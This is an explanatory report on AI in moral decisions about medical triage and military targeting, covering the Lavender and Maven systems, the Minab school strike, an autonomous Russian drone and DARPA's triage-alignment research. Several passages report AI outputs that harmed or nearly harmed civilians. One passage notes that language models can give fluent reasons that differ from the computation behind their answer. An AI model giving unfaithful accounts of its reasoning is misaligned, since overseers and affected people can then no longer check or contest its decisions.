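# AI in high-stakes moral decisions in war, medicine and education, and the case for transparent moral reasoning

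## How an AI system comes to make a moral decision

Armies, hospitals, health insurers and schools use computer systems to help decide whom to attack, whom to treat, whose care to pay for and whose grades to lower. Some of these systems are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Others are statistical models trained on thousands or millions of records. Several of the best-documented systems are fixed formulas that would fit on a page. "AI" here refers to all of these systems.

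This report uses "AI" broadly, to include written scoring rules as well as machine learning. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) reserves the term for machine learning, meaning software that finds patterns in data and generates decisions from them. But a points table written by a committee can send a patient to the back of the queue just as a neural network can, and the committee had to make the same kinds of choice about what matters, though anyone can read those choices in the table. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on bias, points out that critics of "algorithms" usually mean the calculation together with the social setting in which an institution uses it.

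### Two patients and one ventilator

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it, and everyone agrees on their chances of survival. A 30-year-old woman has a 5 per cent chance of surviving without the ventilator and a 45 per cent chance with it. A 72-year-old man has a 40 per cent chance without it and a 90 per cent chance with it.

If the man gets the ventilator, the expected number of survivors is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. If the woman gets it, the expected number is 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. A hospital that wants to save the most lives will therefore treat the man, while one that puts the worst-off first will treat the woman, because she will almost certainly die without the ventilator. Counting years instead of lives also favours her. If she would live another 50 years and he another 12, the ventilator adds 0.40 × 50 = 20 expected years for her and 0.50 × 12 = 6 for him.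 A lottery would give each an even chance of getting it.

More blood tests would not show which of these rules the hospital should follow. The decision is moral as well as technical because it depends on a value judgement about what matters more, which the facts alone cannot settle.

Doctors are familiar with the conflict between favouring the worst-off and maximising total benefit. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* says the two aims are often at odds, and *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a guide for neurosurgeons, adds that anyone who sets out to maximise benefit must still choose whether to save the most lives or the most life-years. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) models this conflict mathematically, using invented patients. Its "efficient" policy first treats the patients who would gain most, while its "fair" policy first treats those who are worst off. Someone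 had to define "best" before the policies could be compared. Under that definition, the best policy depends on the supply of ventilators and the share of vulnerable patients.

*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) distinguishes two tasks, both of which occur in the example. Fact-finding uses inference rules to answer descriptive questions about a person, such as how likely the woman is to survive. Decision-making uses decision rules, such as "largest gain first", to settle how to treat her given those facts. A computer can do both, and it can combine them into a single process. The doctor then sees only one score and can't tell from it which part is prediction and which is policy.

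### Where the values enter

A value judgement can enter an AI system at four points: the goal it maximises, the proxy it learns from, the threshold at which a score triggers action, and the default that a busy person approves. The ventilator rules that New York, Maryland and Colorado prepared for emergencies show the first three clearly, although they involve no machine learning.

The goal of New York's 2015 guidelines is to get the most patients out of hospital alive. Maryland's 2021 rules also give weight to how long patients survive afterwards. In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) compared these approaches using 3,707 admissions from one hospital system in Rochester, New York. They simulated having one ventilator for every two patients and assumed that anyone who went without would die. Compared with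 a lottery, Maryland's rule saved about 8.5 more lives per thousand patients, New York's about 13, and a simple ranking by age, youngest first, about 29.

The age ranking also saved the most life-years, so the conflict between lives and years that divides the invented pair largely disappeared at the scale of a hospital system. But a new conflict arose between saving more lives and equality between groups. New York's rule saved roughly similar numbers per thousand among Black, Hispanic and white patients, while ranking by age saved far more Black and Hispanic patients, who were younger on average, and fewer white ones. Whether equality between groups is worth the additional deaths is another value judgement, and a simulation can only estimate how many there would be.

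Designers of a machine learning system express its goal as a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each error is during training. Kasirzadeh (2021) argues in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* that their choice of function is part of the explanation for any single result. On this view, a job applicant is rejected partly because of what the designers told the system to optimise.

Nobody can measure a patient's chance of survival directly, so a system uses a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. All three states relied on the SOFA score, which adds up points for the failure of different organs. Colorado changed its version in 2021 to reduce suspected racial bias in the part based on creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Maryland adds penalty points for an illness so severe that death is likely within a year. To apply that rule, Herington and colleagues had to choose a numerical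 threshold. They chose a score of 12 or more on an index of the patient's diagnoses, where 12 is the weight given to metastatic cancer, but another team could have defended a different threshold.

A system that learns from data needs a proxy, which engineers call the target variable, before it can learn anything. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that wants software to pick out good employees from job applications. Someone has to decide whether "good" means selling a lot, staying for years or seldom being late, and the people who later use the software may never learn what was decided. Sánchez (2026) observes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the flaw in one health-care algorithm, which used past spending as a proxy for illness, lay in a decision its users could not see.

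Somebody must set the threshold at which to act on an AI system's score. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to act whenever the predicted probability is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent; if the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. The model can estimate the probability, but a person must judge how much worse one error is than the other. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, and Kasirzadeh applies it to algorithms, arguing that somebody must judge which kind of error matters more because no prediction is certain.

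New York's tiers work similarly. Patients with a SOFA score of 7 or less form the top tier, those with 8 to 11 form the next, and a lottery breaks ties within a tier. A patient with a 7 always has priority over a patient with an 8, but has the same chance as a patient with a 1. In the Rochester records, 86 per cent of admissions fell into the top tier, so the lottery would have decided about three in four contests between patients. Ranking by the raw score instead saved about three or four more lives per thousand. Herington and colleagues see a real choice between treating clinically similar patients alike and saving as many as possible.

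Suppose the hospital's screen selects the man by default. A doctor can confirm him with one click but must fill in a form to choose the woman. The doctor is still free to choose her, but only that choice requires a justification, and at four in the morning that requirement may lead a tired doctor to accept the default. The default also determines what happens if nobody acts.

### Support, delegation and automation bias

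In decision support, a system ranks, scores or recommends and a person formally decides, whereas in delegation the system decides without a person approving each case. Sánchez describes a clear medical example of delegation, a program that screens people with diabetes for retinal damage and gives its result without a specialist looking at the images. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of people without the disease.

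People tend to find AI that supports decisions less troubling than AI that makes them because, as Swoboda and Lauwaert explain, a human who decides whether to act on the output can make up for the machine's lack of moral competence. That holds only if the human really checks the output. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking: following wrong advice, and failing to act because no advice came.

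Researchers have produced both in experiments that Sánchez reviews. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced. The experimenters had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a product in clinical use would get wrong, so the result shows that experts are susceptible but not how often they are misled in practice. In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers were tested on cancers that the software had missed. They detected a median of 71 per cent when working alone and 39 per cent with the software's help. In another experiment, the same bad advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system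 or a human expert.

Time pressure and heavy workloads are the conditions that worry people most, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. If that carries over to moral rankings, users may be especially likely to defer to them, because nobody can verify that the woman should have come first by looking again, as a radiologist can with a scan. Decision support can then turn into delegation without anyone having chosen it.

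### Explanation and justification

Suppose the woman dies and her family asks why. The hospital might explain how the decision came about by saying that the system put the man first because his predicted gain was 50 percentage points and hers was 40. Or it might justify the decision as right, or at least acceptable, by saying that it ranks patients by gain to save as many lives as it can, under a policy that a public board approved. This distinction between explanation and justification is standard. Miller (2017) draws it in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026) uses it to work out what an institution must write down so that people can contest its decisions.

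A decision can be explained without being justified, and justified without being explained. Grant and colleagues imagine a judge who decides on bail by tossing a coin and freely admits it. The defendant gets a complete explanation but no justification. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) gives an example of the opposite case, in which a company assures its customers that the best physicians in the country supplied the input for its system. This claim may persuade people without telling them how the system works or where it fails. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) finds explanation without justification in credit scoring. An applicant may hear that being 55 contributed 40 per cent towards the rejection and still not know whether the bank was entitled to count age. Górski concludes that a legal right to an explanation should include a right to a legal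 justification.

A faithful explanation describes the process that actually produced the decision. The surest way to get one is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow how its inputs produce its output. New York's tiers meet this definition, and so does logistic regression, at least for a reader with some training. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The opposite of an interpretable model is a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that a company keeps secret, so even a short formula is a black box if its owner won't disclose it.

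Engineers have developed after-the-fact explanations for black boxes. Some list how much each input contributed. Some give a counterfactual, such as "at 50 or younger you would have got the loan". Others describe a second, simpler model built to imitate the original. Rudin objects that an imitation cannot be fully faithful, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary, and one that agrees with it 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. Even when the predictions agree, the two models may use different inputs. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data that Rudin has worked with. An imitation that uses race could match its predictions closely and lead to the explanation that the model rates a man as dangerous because he is Black, although the model does not use race.

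*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) relays a warning that an after-the-fact explanation may also attribute a decision to a more acceptable factor than the true one. Language models have the same problem, since they can give fluent reasons that differ from the computation that produced the answer.

Rudin maintains that when the data consist of meaningful measurements, interpretable models usually predict about as well as black boxes, so an institution gives up little accuracy by using them. Reading the model shows that the hospital ranks patients by SOFA score, but the hospital still has to explain why it does so.

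### The argument in outline

The case for transparent moral reasoning in these systems can be put in four steps.

1. Decisions about whom to strike, whom to treat or whom to mark down rest on value judgements.
2. People have a claim on which values those judgements use, above all the people whom the decisions affect.
3. They can check which values a system used only if they get the real reasons, which means a faithful explanation.
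4. Such systems should therefore reflect people's values and explain their decisions truthfully.

Similarly, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that in high-stakes settings many people want an AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that can faithfully convey that reasoning. They mainly mean users, such as a doctor who hands over the choice between two patients. *Beyond Individual Triage*, which is about sharing ventilators between regions, says instead that society and its politics should discuss how much weight to give to saving the most lives. These two answers can conflict, because a system might copy a surgeon's priorities exactly and report them truthfully, but still apply a rule that most of the surgeon's patients would reject.

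## Choosing military targets in Gaza and Iran

Before an army strikes, someone has to decide that a person or building is a military target and that hitting it justifies the civilian deaths that may result. Software now helps with both decisions. Enough is public about two systems to trace the process from data to strike. The Israeli army reportedly used Lavender to mark people in Gaza from late 2023, and the US military used the Maven Smart System to assemble and rank sites in Iran in 2026. By most accounts, a person formally approved the strikes in both wars, which makes both systems decision support. Nearly everything known about either system comes from anonymous officers and officials.

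### What the law asks of an attacker

Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, apply to the choice of targets. The first allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. The second, set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires them to take all feasible precautions, including checking that a target is military. The third, proportionality, forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the treaty, but both accept proportionality as binding customary law.

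To apply proportionality, a commander must estimate a strike's military advantage and the civilian harm it would cause, then compare them. Suppose a commander expects a strike to kill the leader of a rocket unit and four of his neighbours. Better intelligence can improve the estimate of civilian deaths and, to some extent, of how much losing its leader would weaken the unit. But whether that advantage justifies the deaths is a judgement that intelligence cannot settle. The treaty gives no formula for weighing military advantage against civilian lives, and leaves the decision to a commander who knows the circumstances of the particular attack.

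### Lavender, from data to strike

Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war described Lavender to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their account in the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call (Abraham, 2024, *‘Lavender’*).

By that account, the army first gave the software data about known operatives of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned what those people had in common and searched for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It then gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Abraham took examples of these features from a 2021 book that the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had published under a pen name. The examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

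The score measures how much a person resembles known operatives, but under the law, whether someone can be targeted depends on whether they belong to an armed group or are taking part in the fighting. Police officers, rescue workers and militants' relatives can use their phones much as militants do. One source added that the training data had counted some civil defence workers as operatives. If so, the software was trained to flag rescue workers.

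Somebody then had to choose the score above which a person became a target. The officers said this threshold changed. When the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, the list grew to include police and civil defence workers. At its peak, it held about 37,000 people.

Officers reviewed the names only briefly, and one source described the human role as a "rubber stamp". That source spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The army did not require officers to check why the software had picked someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

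The Conversation describes another tool, Where's Daddy?, which reportedly tracked marked people and alerted the army when they came home, often to their families. Homes were convenient because they were easy to link to a person. The officers said that for junior operatives the army preferred unguided bombs, which are cheaper than precision weapons and can bring down a whole building.

The last step was to estimate how many civilians would die. The officers said a program took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have fled. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house that normally held ten people counted as holding five. But during an evacuation some houses stand empty and others fill up with displaced relatives, so an estimate that is right on average can be badly wrong about a particular house.

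### The arithmetic of a 10 per cent error rate

About two weeks into the war, according to the same account, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that about 90 per cent had a real connection to Hamas, and the army then approved the list for wide use. On a list of 37,000, an error rate of 10 per cent means

0.10 × 37,000 = 3,700 people

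with a loose connection to an armed group, or none at all. This figure is not a count of people killed. The army did not strike everyone on the list, and the sum assumes that the sample was representative and that the bar stayed where it was when the staff took the sample. Lowering the bar would have raised the error rate, since it adds the people about whom the software is least sure. For the same reason an average of 90 per cent flatters the bottom of the list. If higher scores really did mean a higher chance of being a militant, the people just above the bar were less than 90 per cent likely to be one.

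One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Checking each target's sex would remove any women from the list but leave every wrongly marked man on it.

### How proportionality became a number

Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed each strike on a junior operative to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. For a strike on a commander, the limit could reach 100. The New York Times reported in December 2024, from its own sources, that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. These numbers are therefore better supported than most of what is known about Lavender. They were also new, since the army had earlier reserved such strikes on homes for senior operatives (Fortune, 2024).

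Of the rule's three parts, the limit on deaths replaces the comparison between military advantage and expected harm. Someone in the chain of command decided once, for a whole class of targets, that 15 deaths were not excessive. The rule then used the target's rank in place of the military advantage of killing him, and the housing estimate in place of the expected harm. An officer with a junior operative as a target and an estimate of 12 people did not have to judge whether killing this man justified the expected harm to them.

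Because some targets are misidentified, strikes kill more civilians for each militant than the permitted numbers suggest. If a strike is expected to kill the marked man and 15 others, and there is a 10 per cent chance that he is not a militant, it kills on average 0.9 of a militant and 15.1 civilians, or nearly 17 civilians for each militant. If the strike kills a permitted 20 others, the ratio is above 22.

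A preset number can be lawful, and it can protect civilians. American commanders have used one as a limit above which an officer must ask a superior. Abraham cites a US general from the campaign against Islamic State who said the number was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. Officers working under such a limit must still judge each strike, whereas the Israeli officers described something closer to a standing permission that replaced that judgement.

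### The army's answer

The Israeli army rejects this account. On the day of publication, it said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives (The Washington Times, 2024). In a longer reply, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. The army says its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently, and that officers must weigh military advantage against expected civilian harm for each strike.

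The army's and the officers' accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Both describe a tool that pulls together intelligence on suspected operatives, with a person involved before any bombing. They disagree about whether the tool predicts who is a militant, a factual question that its records would settle. Both could be accurate about how targets were checked, since the army describes its directives and the officers describe what they did under pressure.

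RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, says that claims about the army's AI systems cannot be verified without full access to them, but still judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the army was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The dispute over these systems changes little for the people on the list, since none of them could learn or contest their score.

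### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The Maven Smart System grew out of a project the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage automatically. Palantir, an American software company, makes the current version. It combines more than 150 streams of data, including satellite images and surveillance reports, into one picture that staff can use to pick targets, plan strikes and follow them through.

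Since 2024 Palantir has also offered Claude, Anthropic's language model, to US defence and intelligence agencies. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported, as did others, that Maven ran Claude during the Iran war. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, The Washington Post reported that planners used the combined system to generate and prioritise targets. Claude's contribution to any single target is not public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told interviewers in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab school strike.

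That strike took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of how it happened, drawing on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and US intelligence had classified it as a military site. By 2017 the school and the base had separate entrances and walls between them. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the old classification stayed in place.

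In February 2026 planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's naval division was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but the officials said Maven had cut much of the work to minutes.

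US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had chosen many of them beforehand, so this was the pace of the strikes, not the reviews. But the officials said that the order for such an assault also reduced the time for finalising targets.

Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, expected Maven to warn them about outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, the analysts relied on a check that did not exist, which is a form of automation bias.

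The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such a review was not mandatory, but it had become routine. The officials did not claim that it would certainly have caught the mistake.

### Counting the dead

There is no agreed death toll. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor announced 156 dead in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a teacher. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

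Other counts are higher. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gives more than 165, and *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency, gives more than 170. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that a mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council counted more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children. The mission's numbers also come from Iranian officials, so their agreement with the prosecutor's is not independent confirmation.

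### What the investigations have established about AI

A first internal inquiry found in March that US forces were probably responsible and blamed outdated target data. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, officials thought an AI system was unlikely to have caused the error. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, reports that the inquiry blamed human error, but expresses doubt that anyone can separate human error from the software that shapes what people see.

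Officials who described the later Pentagon inquiry in September listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence, haste and the staff cuts. They did not say that Maven had misidentified the school. As far as anyone has shown, the software passed on a human mistake from years earlier, quickly and in a form that people trusted. The public evidence also does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, offered the opinion in October that a human had made the final decision.

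The UN mission, which focused more on law than on software, concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the US had relied on intelligence placing a senior commander at the site, had failed to verify it adequately, and had acted recklessly. The US State Department rejected the report. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that targeting systems can flag old data and prompt a fresh look, so failing to set them up to do so would itself breach the duty of precaution.

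The families have had no official explanation. The Pentagon finished most of its report months ago, but in October officials planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Newsweek reported that it was still unpublished on 26 November. Bills in both houses of Congress aim to force its release.

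Central Command has tightened its procedures and, as The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these have already caught some anomalies. The added checks are a sensible remedy for stale data, but they also give staff more reason to expect a warning, and so more of an excuse not to check the intelligence themselves when they don't get one.

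A test published in November gives some reason for caution about automated checking. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gave several models public satellite photographs of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025, which show the wall around the school, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of the trials that presented the images as real, more than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The test was much simpler than real targeting, and it is not evidence that Claude picked the school in February. But up-to-date pictures would have been little help to a headquarters that relied on this model alone to interpret them.

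### The case for speed and precision

Commanders have serious reasons for wanting these systems. To hit a missile launcher that moves every hour, an army must find it and approve the strike within the hour, and an army that strikes first may lose fewer of its own people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 in a day. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, reports that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says that AI helps staff get through vast amounts of information while humans make the final decision on what to attack and when.

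There is also a humanitarian argument for using AI in targeting. Software that compares every new image with the last one could detect that a playground has appeared at a barracks, even at the 900th site, when a human analyst would be tired. RUSI accepts that AI could refine targeting in this way.

The effect of targeting software depends on what an army does with the time it saves. If software cuts the work on a target from three hours to five minutes, a headquarters can use the extra time to check the same targets more thoroughly or to add targets. According to accounts from the wars in Gaza and Iran, the armies mostly added targets. That choice, which the software did not require, was a decision about how many mistaken deaths to accept for a faster campaign.

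### Do soldiers check the machine?

The best-known experiments on automation bias in military decisions have mostly tested civilians. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course might therefore make a soldier more likely to defer to AI, though the study compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

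Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied the decision to kill more directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their participants, also civilians, saw a rapid series of images in a simulated drone mission, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their decision in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell sharply. No lives were at stake, however, and trained officers may well be harder to sway.

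The clearest evidence about soldiers themselves comes from accidents. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the batteries ran largely automatically and that the crews had learned in training to trust the software. Automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the crews seldom faced those, and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The Minab school inquiry adds a second case if the officials have described it correctly. These cases can't give an error rate as an experiment could, but they involved trained people doing the real job.

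### A drone with nobody to say no

Investigators believe that no human checked the target of a small Russian drone that killed three civilians on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. The drone dived towards a petrol station and hit the wall of a building next to it, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men in their forties. Ukrainian commanders and drone experts told the New York Times that operators had sent the drone to the area, and that its onboard software then picked the exact target, probably the station's propane tanks. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* retells the findings at length.

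The evidence that the drones chose their own targets is good but not conclusive. Drones recovered from the region carried a small commercial Nvidia computer and had no antennas for remote control. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, explains that missing antennas prove little on their own, because a drone can also fly a preset route. The stronger evidence came from an unencrypted module, whose images and code indicated that its makers had trained the software to recognise and attack objects such as propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

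This was delegation. People had already chosen propane tanks as a class of target and picked the neighbourhood, but nobody was watching that day to weigh the harm to people standing near the tanks against the tanks' value as targets. Lavender's preset number at least required an estimate of how many would die. Diplomats in Geneva are negotiating rules for autonomous weapons, and many critics hold that a machine should never decide to kill. But a ban on such weapons would not cover Lavender or Maven.

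### Whose limits does a military model follow?

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a company that makes an AI model may limit how the military uses it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on freedom to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, the day before the Minab strike, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for the military. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label originally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

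In August a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

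The Pentagon has a point about accountability, because voters can remove a government that wages war badly but not a software company that could alter or withdraw a model during a military campaign. Anthropic's case rests partly on its knowledge of its own product. After the Vals test, a spokesman repeated that today's leading systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and a buyer who wants the model for that purpose has reason to take that warning seriously.

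Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans would not have covered the Minab strike. A human approved the strike, according to the official account, and the people in the building were not Americans under surveillance. The Pentagon's standard of lawful use did cover it, because the law already required the attackers to verify that the building was a military target.

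## Training AI to triage casualties as a medic would

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding AI that would triage casualties by deciding whom to treat first. Its programme, In the Moment, focuses on decisions where trusted decision-makers disagree. According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI To Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Matt Turek, who managed the programme, had in mind cases that have no correct answer and are made harder by uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values. He expected the work to support both fully automated systems and ones that a human could overrule.

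There are good reasons to want AI's help with triage. After a gunman fired on a concert crowd in Las Vegas in 2017, one nearby hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds, and a small team had to sort them within hours. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya et al., 2025) uses this case to show what a medic can face, and argues that some decisions come too fast for a human to supervise.

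Any system that takes over these decisions will favour some patients over others, even if nobody has chosen which. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, gave four small language models 62 triage scenarios in which each option stood for a high or low level of an attribute such as fairness or risk aversion. Without further instructions, one model, Falcon-7B, chose the high option about 61 per cent of the time. The researchers then described the attribute they wanted and combined several runs. The best model, Llama 2 13B, chose the high option 83 per cent of the time when asked for high, and the low option 86 per cent of the time when asked for low. On average, steering towards low attributes, which for fairness means favouritism, worked about as well as steering towards high ones.

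In the Moment's approach is to set these tendencies deliberately, so that they match those of a particular person.

### Four priorities on which medics differ

The programme's main evaluation with military medics measured four attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues define in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*.

- Merit focus is how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation. A medic with a high merit focus treats the victim of a bomb before the man who set it off.
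- Affiliation focus is how far someone ranks patients by their closeness to the medic's own military unit.
- Personal safety is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous.
- Search or stay is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating those already found.

The scales describe how a medic decides but don't grade the decision, so a score of 90 for affiliation focus is neither a pass nor a fail.

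Choosing the attributes is a value judgement, and the researchers' choice has changed over time. The 2024 scenarios included fairness, which Hu and colleagues defined as treating people the same whatever their group or past actions. Affiliation focus and merit focus measure departures from this. Other studies in the programme used "value of life", the priority someone gives to saving the most lives, and "quality of life", the priority they give to patients likely to recover well. None of the four attributes in the main evaluation measures how urgently a patient needs treatment.

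### From a medic's answers to a choice of patient

Researchers first have to profile how the medic makes decisions, using answers to short scenarios that each pose a hard choice meant to reveal one attribute. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 such questions per person for each scenario. That was too many for an experiment, so they asked about 12 per attribute in one study and six in the next, and used statistical smoothing to estimate the rest.

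A language model then rates the options. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains the version built by Kitware, an American software company. For each attribute in the profile, the model receives the scenario, the attribute's definition and five similar examples with their correct ratings. It then writes a reason and a score for every option. The researchers can run it several times and average the scores.

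The last step is arithmetic. If an option scores s₁, s₂ and so on, and the medic's profile has target values t₁, t₂ and so on, the program calculates

distance = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …]

and picks the option with the smallest distance. The language model never chooses a patient directly.

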